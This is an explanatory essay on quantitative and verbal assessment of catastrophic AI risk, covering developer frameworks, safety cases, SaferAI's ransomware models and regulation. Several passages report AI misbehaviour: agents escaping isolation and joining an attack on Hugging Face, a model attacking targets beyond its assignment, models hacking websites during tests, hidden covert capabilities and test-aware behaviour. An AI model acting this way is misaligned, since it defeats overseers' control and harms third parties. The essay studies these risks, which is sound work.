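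A definition can't settle how to decide, because calling a risk existential describes how bad the outcome would be and leaves open whether its probability is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 trillion. It is also impossible to refuse every risk of extinction, and money spent on asteroids is not available for pandemics. Hanger-Kopp and Handmer concede that in practice societies already trade the future for business as usual. They regard this as a failing, and they are right where nobody has considered the danger at all.

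Their suggestion of fixed limits is more useful than the ban on trade-offs. A limit can stop officials from accepting a small chance of extinction for a small convenience, and it is harder to manipulate than a long calculation. The usual objection is that a limit on danger alone ignores the benefits and makes policy too cautious. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent accepts this only in part, replying that a limit on expected deaths can reflect benefits indirectly if it is set by comparison with trade-offs that people already generally accept.

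Whoever chooses the limit then makes the trade-off. If Parliament allowed no new technology with more than a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction, the government would have to delay this one even if the delay cost 5,000 units, half the cost of the catastrophe. Members who thought that too expensive would soon propose a looser limit of 1 in 10,000.

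## How do AI developers and regulators assess catastrophic risk?

Parliament could enforce a limit of 1 in a million only if somebody estimated the risk of each new technology. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, do most of the assessing for those systems, under rules they largely wrote themselves. Ziosi and colleagues compared these companies' practice with each step of the standard process, which the school followed for its trip to the lake. The differences begin at the first step, when an organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate.

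### Limits on what a model can do

Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying.

AI developers mostly use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets one for chemical and biological weapons in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic's safeguards at this level include programs that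 screen conversations for dangerous requests, and protection against theft of the model.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model rated Critical could open up entirely new routes, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out Critical abilities in cyber attack. In September, OpenAI placed the model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar *critical capability levels*.

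A capability threshold describes a hazard, in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, because it leaves out how likely the harm is. Two copies of a model that can explain how to make a dangerous virus would cross the same threshold even if one were open to anyone with an internet connection and the other only to fifty vetted hospital laboratories. The first would be much riskier, and its risk could rise without any change in the model if a terrorist group took an interest in viruses.

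Developers still have good reasons to prefer capability thresholds. They can test what a model can do before they release it, but there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics to show how often one might happen. A threshold can also trigger precautions before anyone is hurt. Anthropic adds that AI is developing too fast for the company to specify in advance exactly which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough.

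### Working back from a tolerable risk

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung accept that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether to release a model. They propose that companies first state how much risk is tolerable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making release decisions.

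In an example with invented numbers, a regulator tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Experts estimate that 20 groups a year would attempt one, each with a one in a million chance of success without AI. The risk without AI is therefore 1 in 50,000 a year, so AI could make success five times as likely before the risk reached the limit. The developer can then set a testable threshold, such as volunteers with the model's help completing the hardest laboratory steps five times as often as volunteers without it.

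The threshold is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. If 200 groups would try, for example, the risk exceeds the limit even without AI. But the experts can make their estimates publicly and well before a launch, instead of in the week before it.

Siméon Campos and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 by pairing each level of capability with a required level of protection. For example, if a model made an attack fifty times as likely to succeed, safeguards that stopped nine in ten attempts would bring the risk back down to the limit.

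Developers would also have to share the limit. If ten of them each added a risk of 1 in 10,000, the total would be about 1 in 1,000. In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency for everyone. Risks also add up within a company, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers usually judge each type of risk separately and rarely explain how to combine them.

### Safer than the competition

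Anthropic used to promise more in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* than it does now. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that the first version set out the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and that Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put them in place in time. In the May 2025 version, the company still promised to act promptly to reduce risk to "acceptable levels" if the required safeguards were not ready, but it did not put a number on "acceptable".

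In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said that it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

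This reasoning makes it important to assess *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to some baseline. A comparable rule for European railways requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing ones. But Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers use different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the twenty-fifth after the original could be more than ten times as risky as the original, even if no single increase looks alarming.

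Anthropic partly guards against this. It promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk. Anthropic is right that one company's pause might achieve little, but careless companies can use the same argument. Anthropic concludes that the best solution is for third parties to oversee all frontier developers and judge their safety arguments.

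### Finding and measuring the hazards

The next steps are to identify the hazards and analyse them. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies focus on a few dangerous abilities, especially those related to weapons and AI research. Companies pay less attention to who will use a model and which tools it will be connected to, although these also affect the risk.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The August 2026 report covers the dangers of chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and *misaligned* models, which act in ways their developers would reject. For misalignment, it lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as undermining safety research, escaping from the company's computers and interfering with government decisions. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the list useful but objects that ruling out eight routes does not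 rule out the rest, which Kaplan and Garrick would have covered with an "other" category.

The main method of analysis is to test the model's abilities. Testers may underestimate these abilities if they give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will. Small changes in a question's wording can also change the results, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

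Models are also becoming too capable for the tests to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Anthropic therefore based this rating mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

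Anthropic has since defined this threshold more precisely. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double speed would fit in two years of progress and multiply it by 81. Analysts would still have to determine how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from extra staff and chips.

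Mowshowitz doubts that definitions will bind anyone when it matters. He expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to be careful with an obviously dangerous model even if it has not technically crossed one. That may lead to sensible decisions, but it removes the main advantage of setting a threshold beforehand.

### "Very low but not negligible"

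Anthropic describes the risk from misalignment in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that accompanies the model, rated the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low".

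None of these summary ratings includes a probability or a time period, and the policy does not require Anthropic to provide either. The only guide to severity is the policy's definition of catastrophic risks, which lists existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples.

People read such words very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. "Very low" is even vaguer. One reader might take it to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, so their estimates of the expected loss would differ by a factor of 1,000. The missing time period also matters, because if a rating covers only the months until the next model arrives, the risks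 from successive models add up.

The summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 originally described alignment risk as "low". On 25 June 2026, Anthropic changed this to "very low" to match the body of the document (Anthropic, 2026). Readers could not tell from these labels whether the original summary had overstated the risk by a factor of two or a thousand.

Anthropic made the later change to "low" deliberately, explaining that it had become less certain after companies disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Raising the rating for that reason makes sense, just as allowing for the chance of bad fuel nearly tripled the average accident frequency at the chemical plant. But "low" now describes both the size of the risk and the weakness of the evidence, which Aven wants analysts to report separately.

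Outside reviewers can check the reasoning even without numbers. METR (2026) agreed with the rating for Claude Opus 4.6 but considered several of the supporting claims weak. Its reviewers said they would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks without an incident is weak evidence about a rare event. By the rule of three, six such weeks are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one major incident every two weeks. Sabotage might also do no visible harm for years.

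### Arguing that a system is safe

In the August report, Anthropic defines the risk from misalignment as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards would fail to prevent. As Mowshowitz describes it, the argument divides misalignment into three kinds: forms that Anthropic already knows about, unknown forms that appear in many situations, and unknown forms that appear only in particular contexts. The risk from each is a product of three factors:

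probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards miss

This is much like an event tree, and it is a sensible way to organise the problem. However, the factors are phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which cannot be multiplied together.

The factors also share a weak point. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to work against their overseers without being noticed. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned and a 1% chance that monitoring would miss it. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. But they could be linked, like the failures of the two pumps that shared a diesel. A misaligned model that was good at hiding might escape notice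 half the time, which would raise the chance of both to 1 in 200.

Mowshowitz argues that if misalignment were widespread and still unknown, it must already have escaped detection, so safeguards would probably not stop the harm. He also questions the monitoring, because Anthropic discovered only in a later review that models had hacked real websites during its tests.

This type of argument is an early form of *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on one platform, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988. Ziosi and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use them for some AI risks.

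In a 2024 paper on safety cases, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four arguments a developer could use to show that a model is safe. The model may be unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards may be strong enough to prevent one, the model may be trustworthy despite its abilities, or AI advisers that have earned people's trust may judge it safe. Anthropic expects early safety cases to rely heavily on the first argument. As models improve, it expects to need more evidence about safeguards and how the models tend to behave.

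Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true and each is 99% certain, the conclusion is only about 90% certain. To be 99.9% sure of the conclusion, the developer would have to be 99.99% sure of each claim. The claims are rarely independent, as the example of covert capabilities shows.

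People who set out to show that a system is safe may also overlook evidence that it isn't. In 2006, a year after contractors completed a safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft, one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the contractors had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard. Leveson therefore recommends asking analysts to show that a system is *unsafe*. Ziosi and colleagues add that safety cases suit mature technologies and could create false confidence about AI, because no case can rule out unknown risks.

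In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training runs. A safety case made at that stage could still prevent a dangerous model from being built, but there would be no finished model to test.

Someone other than the author of a safety case needs the power to reject it. The operator of a British oil platform must satisfy a regulator. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on a Risk Report. An external review is compulsory only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review but, according to Mowshowitz, did not for the August report.

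### Safeguards and follow-up

Guide 51's preferred way to treat a risk is to design out the danger. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning complex science, but it works less well against simpler tendencies such as abusive language. Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, but users can often recover it with further training or carefully chosen prompts.

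People actively try to get past most other safeguards. In one public competition, participants carried out more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Developers therefore can't assume that a safeguard that worked in earlier tests will keep working.

For the final step, monitoring, the school kept notes of its near misses. AI researchers have public databases of incidents, but these depend largely on voluntary reports and over-represent events that attract attention. Developers also publish little about how people use their models, so outsiders can't easily calculate how often something goes wrong.

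### What regulators ask for

Two widely used guides to AI risk are voluntary and were written mainly for narrower systems than general-purpose models. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies the steps of ISO 31000 to AI. The AI Risk Management Framework, published the same year by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Both work best when a system has a definite purpose, such as reading X-rays, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of them unknown to its developer. NIST added a guide to generative AI in 2024, but the framework leaves organisations to decide how much risk they will tolerate.

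The European Union's AI Act defines risk as Guide 51 does. A code of practice published in 2025 gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the Act. The code covers weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. A developer must model how each could cause harm, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model's abilities improve later or the safeguards fail.

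The code is much less strict about the form of the estimate. Ziosi and colleagues note that a developer may use a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another suitable format. The code's examples include a single word such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high", and numerical ranges for probability and damage in euros. A developer can therefore comply by using a verbal matrix with all the defects of the library's matrix. The code also asks developers to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and makes estimates of harm optional.

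Developers must use "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that the code does not define these and that experts do not agree on what they are. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has not had that power long enough to establish what counts as an adequate estimate.

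California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. It also sets a figure for severity, which is far lower than the harm that the companies have in mind:

| Rule or framework | Harm it is concerned with |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
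| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems |

None of the three sets a maximum tolerable probability for the harm. SB 53's category, like the top band of the British matrix, has no upper limit. Regulators could fix much of this without settling how dangerous AI is by requiring companies to report a range for the probability, a range for the number of deaths, the period that both cover, and how strong the evidence is. The ranges would probably be wide, but readers could compare them between companies and see whether the risk was rising from one model to the next.

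## Can catastrophic harm from AI be modelled quantitatively?

A company needs a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe before it can report a range. Engineers would break the accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. Ziosi and colleagues find that such methods have been used comparatively little for frontier AI. There have been several attempts, though, and one of the first dealt with the worst possible outcome.

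### A fault tree for superintelligence

In 2017 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than people in every respect. They concentrated on a system that reaches this level by repeatedly improving its own design. Broadly, the top of the tree is an AND gate, so the catastrophe occurs only if the system becomes too powerful for anyone to stop and then acts in ways that do catastrophic harm. Lower branches show how each of these could happen, for instance because developers fail to contain the system or to give it safe goals. Barrett and Baum also marked where people could intervene.

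The tree's branches came from published arguments about superintelligence, and the probabilities were left to later work. Nobody has been able to supply convincing ones, because no superintelligence has ever existed and there is no data on how often its parts fail. If a catastrophe needs five conditions, and informed people put the probability of each anywhere between 10% and 90%, the product could be anything from 1 in 100,000 to 59%. The conditions also depend on one another, since a system clever enough to escape containment would probably be good at defeating the other safeguards too. The tree was still useful for showing what people disagreed about.

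### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has got much further by choosing a narrower problem. In December 2025 it published a general method and applied it to cyber attacks by people who misuse AI. Murray and colleagues describe six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the danger.
2. Break each scenario into factors that somebody can estimate.
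3. Estimate those factors for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI can do, such as its scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation, keeping the uncertainty.

For cyber attacks there are four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

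Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine of these models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They listed combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, then removed near-duplicates, unrealistic cases such as hobbyists attacking a power grid, and cases in which AI would make little difference. The remaining nine range from an amateur tricking a firm into paying a false invoice to a government stealing missile designs.

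They also favoured attacks that had been common in the past. This gave them data, but it is poorly suited to finding an unprecedented catastrophe. In one of the most destructive scenarios, a hostile state cuts off electricity to about a million customers, which would be a national emergency but very far from a global catastrophe.

### A year of ransomware

The most fully documented scenario concerns ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. The attackers are gangs of about ten people. They break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in websites or other equipment connected to the internet, steal data and then encrypt the files. These are the baseline figures:

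| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |
| Ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |

The ransom figure assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The chance of success comes from nine steps, all of which the gang must complete. They include getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%), gaining an administrator's powers (70%) and encrypting the files (80%). Multiplying all nine gives 6.4%. The baseline harm is then:

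10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Each input has its own chain of assumptions. To count the gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 "affiliates", who rent ransomware from its developers, and assumed that 200 of them were gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of these gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the gangs that do both get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten. They admit that the evidence for the second 40% is unclear. If the true share were 80%, the estimated number of gangs and the estimated harm would both double.

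They could check part of the result. The model implies that each gang collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. Scaled up to everyone in the trade, that is roughly $600 million. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million for 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the harm in the scenario. The check also can't test the model's factors separately, because 400 attempts with a 3.2% chance of success would bring in the same money as 200 with a 6.4% chance.

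### From test scores to crimes

To account for AI, Murray and colleagues used two existing benchmarks. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench consists of real software flaws of the kind companies pay outsiders to report. The experts imagined that criminals had an AI that could solve a particular task and every easier one, and estimated things such as how many gangs there would be and how often they would break in.

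Some of the links between tests and crimes are weak. Murray and colleagues matched the size of ransom payments to Cybench because it includes cryptography puzzles, but they concede that the payments probably have little to do with either benchmark. AI systems also do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The system with the best published result on BountyBench solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. To fit this result onto a single scale, the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

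The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. The nine took part in a form of *Delphi study*, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. For each factor and each level of AI, they gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two extremes. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, one scenario required 50 such answers from each person. Unsurprisingly, the answers were uneven. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task linked to one factor.

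The human experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the rest, the researchers used simulated experts, copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 told to answer as five different specialists. The simulated experts also did the ransomware scenario, so that the results could be compared. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Small gaps in several factors multiply, so the human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the total harm were in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimates.

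Finally, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. Drawing all the factors from one expert keeps a pessimist's high estimates together. Mixing them with an optimist's would make extreme results look rarer than any of the experts believed.

### What came out

With the simulated experts, the ransomware scenario gave these results for yearly harm:

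| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve the hardest tasks chosen | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The difference between the $103 million and the baseline of $102 million doesn't show how much AI adds. The baseline is the product of the most likely values, while the figures in the table come from simulations. The two methods would give different answers even for identical inputs, because most of the ranges are lopsided. For example, the most likely number of gangs is 10, but it could be 40 and can't be below zero.

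The ranges are more informative than the middle figures. With the AI of October 2025, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. The human experts' results were even more skewed. Three-quarters of the simulated outcomes fell below their average, so a few very bad possibilities accounted for much of the expected harm.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 increased the expected harm. The largest relative increase was for amateurs who send fraudulent emails, even though neither benchmark tests the ability to write a persuasive email. In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated harm fell. The simulated experts had reasoned that clumsy AI tools would hinder a skilled attacker. This is possible, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which alone lowers the average, so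 part of the fall comes from a flaw in the estimates.

All nine models assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders do not respond with new defences. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and publish them mainly so that critics can say which ones are wrong.

### Bands instead of points

In 2025 Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a different adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment, which starts from the AI system rather than from a list of known crimes. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors go through four groups of features: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each feature, they ask what harm could follow if the system performed well and if it performed badly. They then trace the path forwards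 from the feature to the harm, and backwards from the harm to whatever would make it possible.

This search should find more unfamiliar dangers than SaferAI's preference for common attacks, although Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. They summarise the probability estimate as a product of three terms:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

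Assessors place their estimates in bands that each cover one or more powers of ten, then combine likelihood and severity in a matrix with ten levels of risk. The matrix's severity scale runs from marginal to globally catastrophic, which avoids the main fault of the British matrix. But multiplying bands together quickly produces a very wide range. If the three terms are 10–100%, 1–10% and 0.1–1%, the product lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Reporting only the middle of that range hides most of the uncertainty the bands were meant to show.

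### Thresholds from a Bayesian network

Another proposal uses *Bayesian networks* to decide where a threshold should be. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a probability that depends on the items leading to it. SaferAI uses one for its calculations, but Jackson and colleagues discuss a separate framework for setting thresholds. In their view, such networks are useful because they show which steps depend on which and let analysts revise the whole calculation when a new test result or incident comes in.

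With invented numbers, suppose a regulator will tolerate a 1% yearly chance of a serious cyber attack that uses a certain model. If the model can write working attack code, the chance is 5%, and if it can't, 0.2%. Before any tests, the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that it can. The overall risk is then:

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.68%

The model now passes a test that 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones pass. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it can write the code rises from 10% to 47%, and the risk rises to about 2.5%. The regulator can also work backwards from a risk of 1%, which corresponds to a one-in-six probability that the model can write the code. Any evidence that raises the probability above one in six should trigger extra safeguards.

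The threshold is now explicitly linked to harm, unlike most companies' capability thresholds, but it still depends on guessed inputs. If the chance of an attack with a dangerous model were 1% instead of 5%, no test result could push the risk over the limit. Large networks also need many more such inputs than experts can sensibly provide.

### Writers and underwriters

None of these methods can assess a danger that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem and divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. It proposes a permanent process to imagine more of the third group. One team writes detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each catastrophe. Decision-makers receive the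 combined results, and the process repeats.

Their precedent is American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb on a named street corner in Atlanta, down to the radioactive material, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods downwind. No such attack had taken place. Carpenter and colleagues begin with a standard insurance model, in which the total loss by time t is the sum of the losses from every event so far:

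X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events and each Z is the loss from one of them. The scenarios help underwriters estimate Z for events with no history.

The Atlanta exercise supports only half of the proposal. Insurers could estimate what they would lose if the bomb exploded because they knew which buildings and workers they covered, but they were not asked how likely an explosion was. Detailed stories can also mislead people about likelihood. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. Forecasters whose version included a Soviet invasion of Poland gave higher probabilities than those asked about the break alone, although adding a condition cannot make an event more likely. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters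 to stay independent, which should help, but detailed stories can mislead underwriters too.

The insurance model also allows for repeated losses. That suits car bombs and would suit many AI accidents, but not extinction, which can happen only once.

### Why misuse is easier to model

Probabilistic risk assessment works best when analysts can list the ways a system could fail, the system's parts stay the same, and there are records of how similar parts have performed. Ransomware meets the first condition fairly well, because a gang has to break in, take control and lock the files, and security researchers have catalogued how gangs do each of these. Records of attacks also exist, but they are incomplete because victims often keep attacks quiet and criminals don't report failed attempts.

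It does badly on stability. In the survey that supplied the recovery costs, the average for companies of all sizes fell from $2.83 million to $1.53 million in a single year. If AI doubled the harm from ransomware, swings of that size could easily hide the effect. The AI changes even faster. Less than a year after SaferAI ran its simulations, OpenAI placed a model at its Critical level for cyber attack.

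Loss of control meets none of the three conditions. SaferAI takes existing crime and estimates how much worse AI makes it, but no AI system has ever seized control of anything important, so there is no baseline to multiply. Murray and colleagues have the same problem with new kinds of human attack. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero.

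Human criminals also have familiar aims, so analysts can assume that a ransomware gang wants money and will avoid unprofitable work. A misaligned AI's aims are the main uncertainty, and a benchmark of hacking puzzles measures only what it could do if it tried. Analysts also can't count copies of an AI as they count gangs, because gangs make separate decisions, while a million copies of one model share any hidden flaw, much as the two pumps shared a diesel.

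*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) makes a related distinction between linear and non-linear risks. Traditional methods work for linear risks, in which one step leads to the next. For non-linear risks, in which small failures interact and feed back on each other, as Perrow described, Chin recommends methods such as Leveson's. He classes the misuse of AI to make biological and similar weapons as linear. That is reasonable for the attack itself, but the number of people an engineered virus would kill depends on travel, panic and governments' reactions, which feed back on each other.

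SaferAI's detailed tests of its method have so far been on cyber attacks, but it intends the method to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control too. The method is not meant for slow, diffuse harms such as disruption of the job market. SaferAI can at least use the lack of recent biological attacks to set an upper limit on their risk. The lack of loss-of-control incidents is weaker evidence, because it covers only a few years of systems much weaker than the ones people worry about.

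### Escaped agents as near misses

Nuclear engineers had few accidents to study, so they studied precursors. In 2026, AI developers began to report events that look similar. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

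In September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on an early version of OpenAI's Astra. According to The Next Web, the institute ran the tests entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software those targets relied on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

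Engineers estimate risk from precursors by multiplying the number of such events by the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Both numbers are difficult to estimate here, especially the second. The 700 agents were in contact with one another, so the break-in is better treated as one event than as 700, like the three meltdowns at Fukushima. The remaining safeguard at the chemical plant was a pump with a known failure rate, but nobody has a diagram of what stands between a break-in at Hugging Face and a global catastrophe. Five such events a year would mean a yearly risk of 0.5% if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe, and 0.0005% if that chance were 1 in a million.

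The incidents can still show that a risk model is wrong. If a developer's safety case assumed that agents would break out of a test once in a hundred years, two independent break-outs in a single year would have a probability of about 1 in 20,000, and the developer should abandon the assumption. If testers repeat the institute's test on each new AI model, they can at least use the percentages to see whether the tendency is growing. Repeated this way, the test would be close to the bench tests that engineers run on valves. The percentages can't be read as frequencies for everyday use, because the safeguards were off and the targets were simulated.

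### What nobody has checked

Jackson and colleagues' paper came out of a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It sorts the unsolved problems into five groups: how to structure the models, how much of the danger they should cover, how to combine evidence with expert opinion, how to validate and update the results, and who should be responsible for all this. Some problems come from missing data, and others from disagreement about concepts or from institutions that do not cooperate. The authors, who include Wisakanto and several SaferAI researchers, have good reason to know about these gaps, but they do not claim to solve any of them.

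The gaps in validation are the most serious, because without validation nobody can tell whether the other problems have been solved. Jackson and colleagues want ways to measure the quality of a risk model and to track its assumptions, so that people notice when one stops being true. In SaferAI's own checks, a specialist reviewed each baseline, another looked for implausible figures among the simulated experts' estimates, and the researchers compared simulated experts with human ones. These checks test only whether people find the numbers reasonable, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the truth.

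Better tests are possible for the individual parts of a risk model, as they were for the Reactor Safety Study. Researchers could give an AI model to some volunteers but not others, and measure how many in each group break into a practice network. These studies are expensive and can test only today's AI, and nobody could run a realistic one on a leading state's spies.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models also need independent evaluators, rules about who may see which details, and institutions to keep them up to date. Sharing the details is risky because a careful model of a biological attack would show an attacker which step most needed improving.

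### A number or a word

SaferAI defends numerical predictions because they can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from some type of attack tenfold, and the damage stays the same, the modellers will have to explain why. A prediction that AI will increase it "significantly" is compatible with almost any result. Numbers also let a critic disagree with one part of a model. A reader who believes there are 20 ransomware gangs, twice as many as the model assumes, can double the answer, which isn't possible with an estimate like Anthropic's "low".

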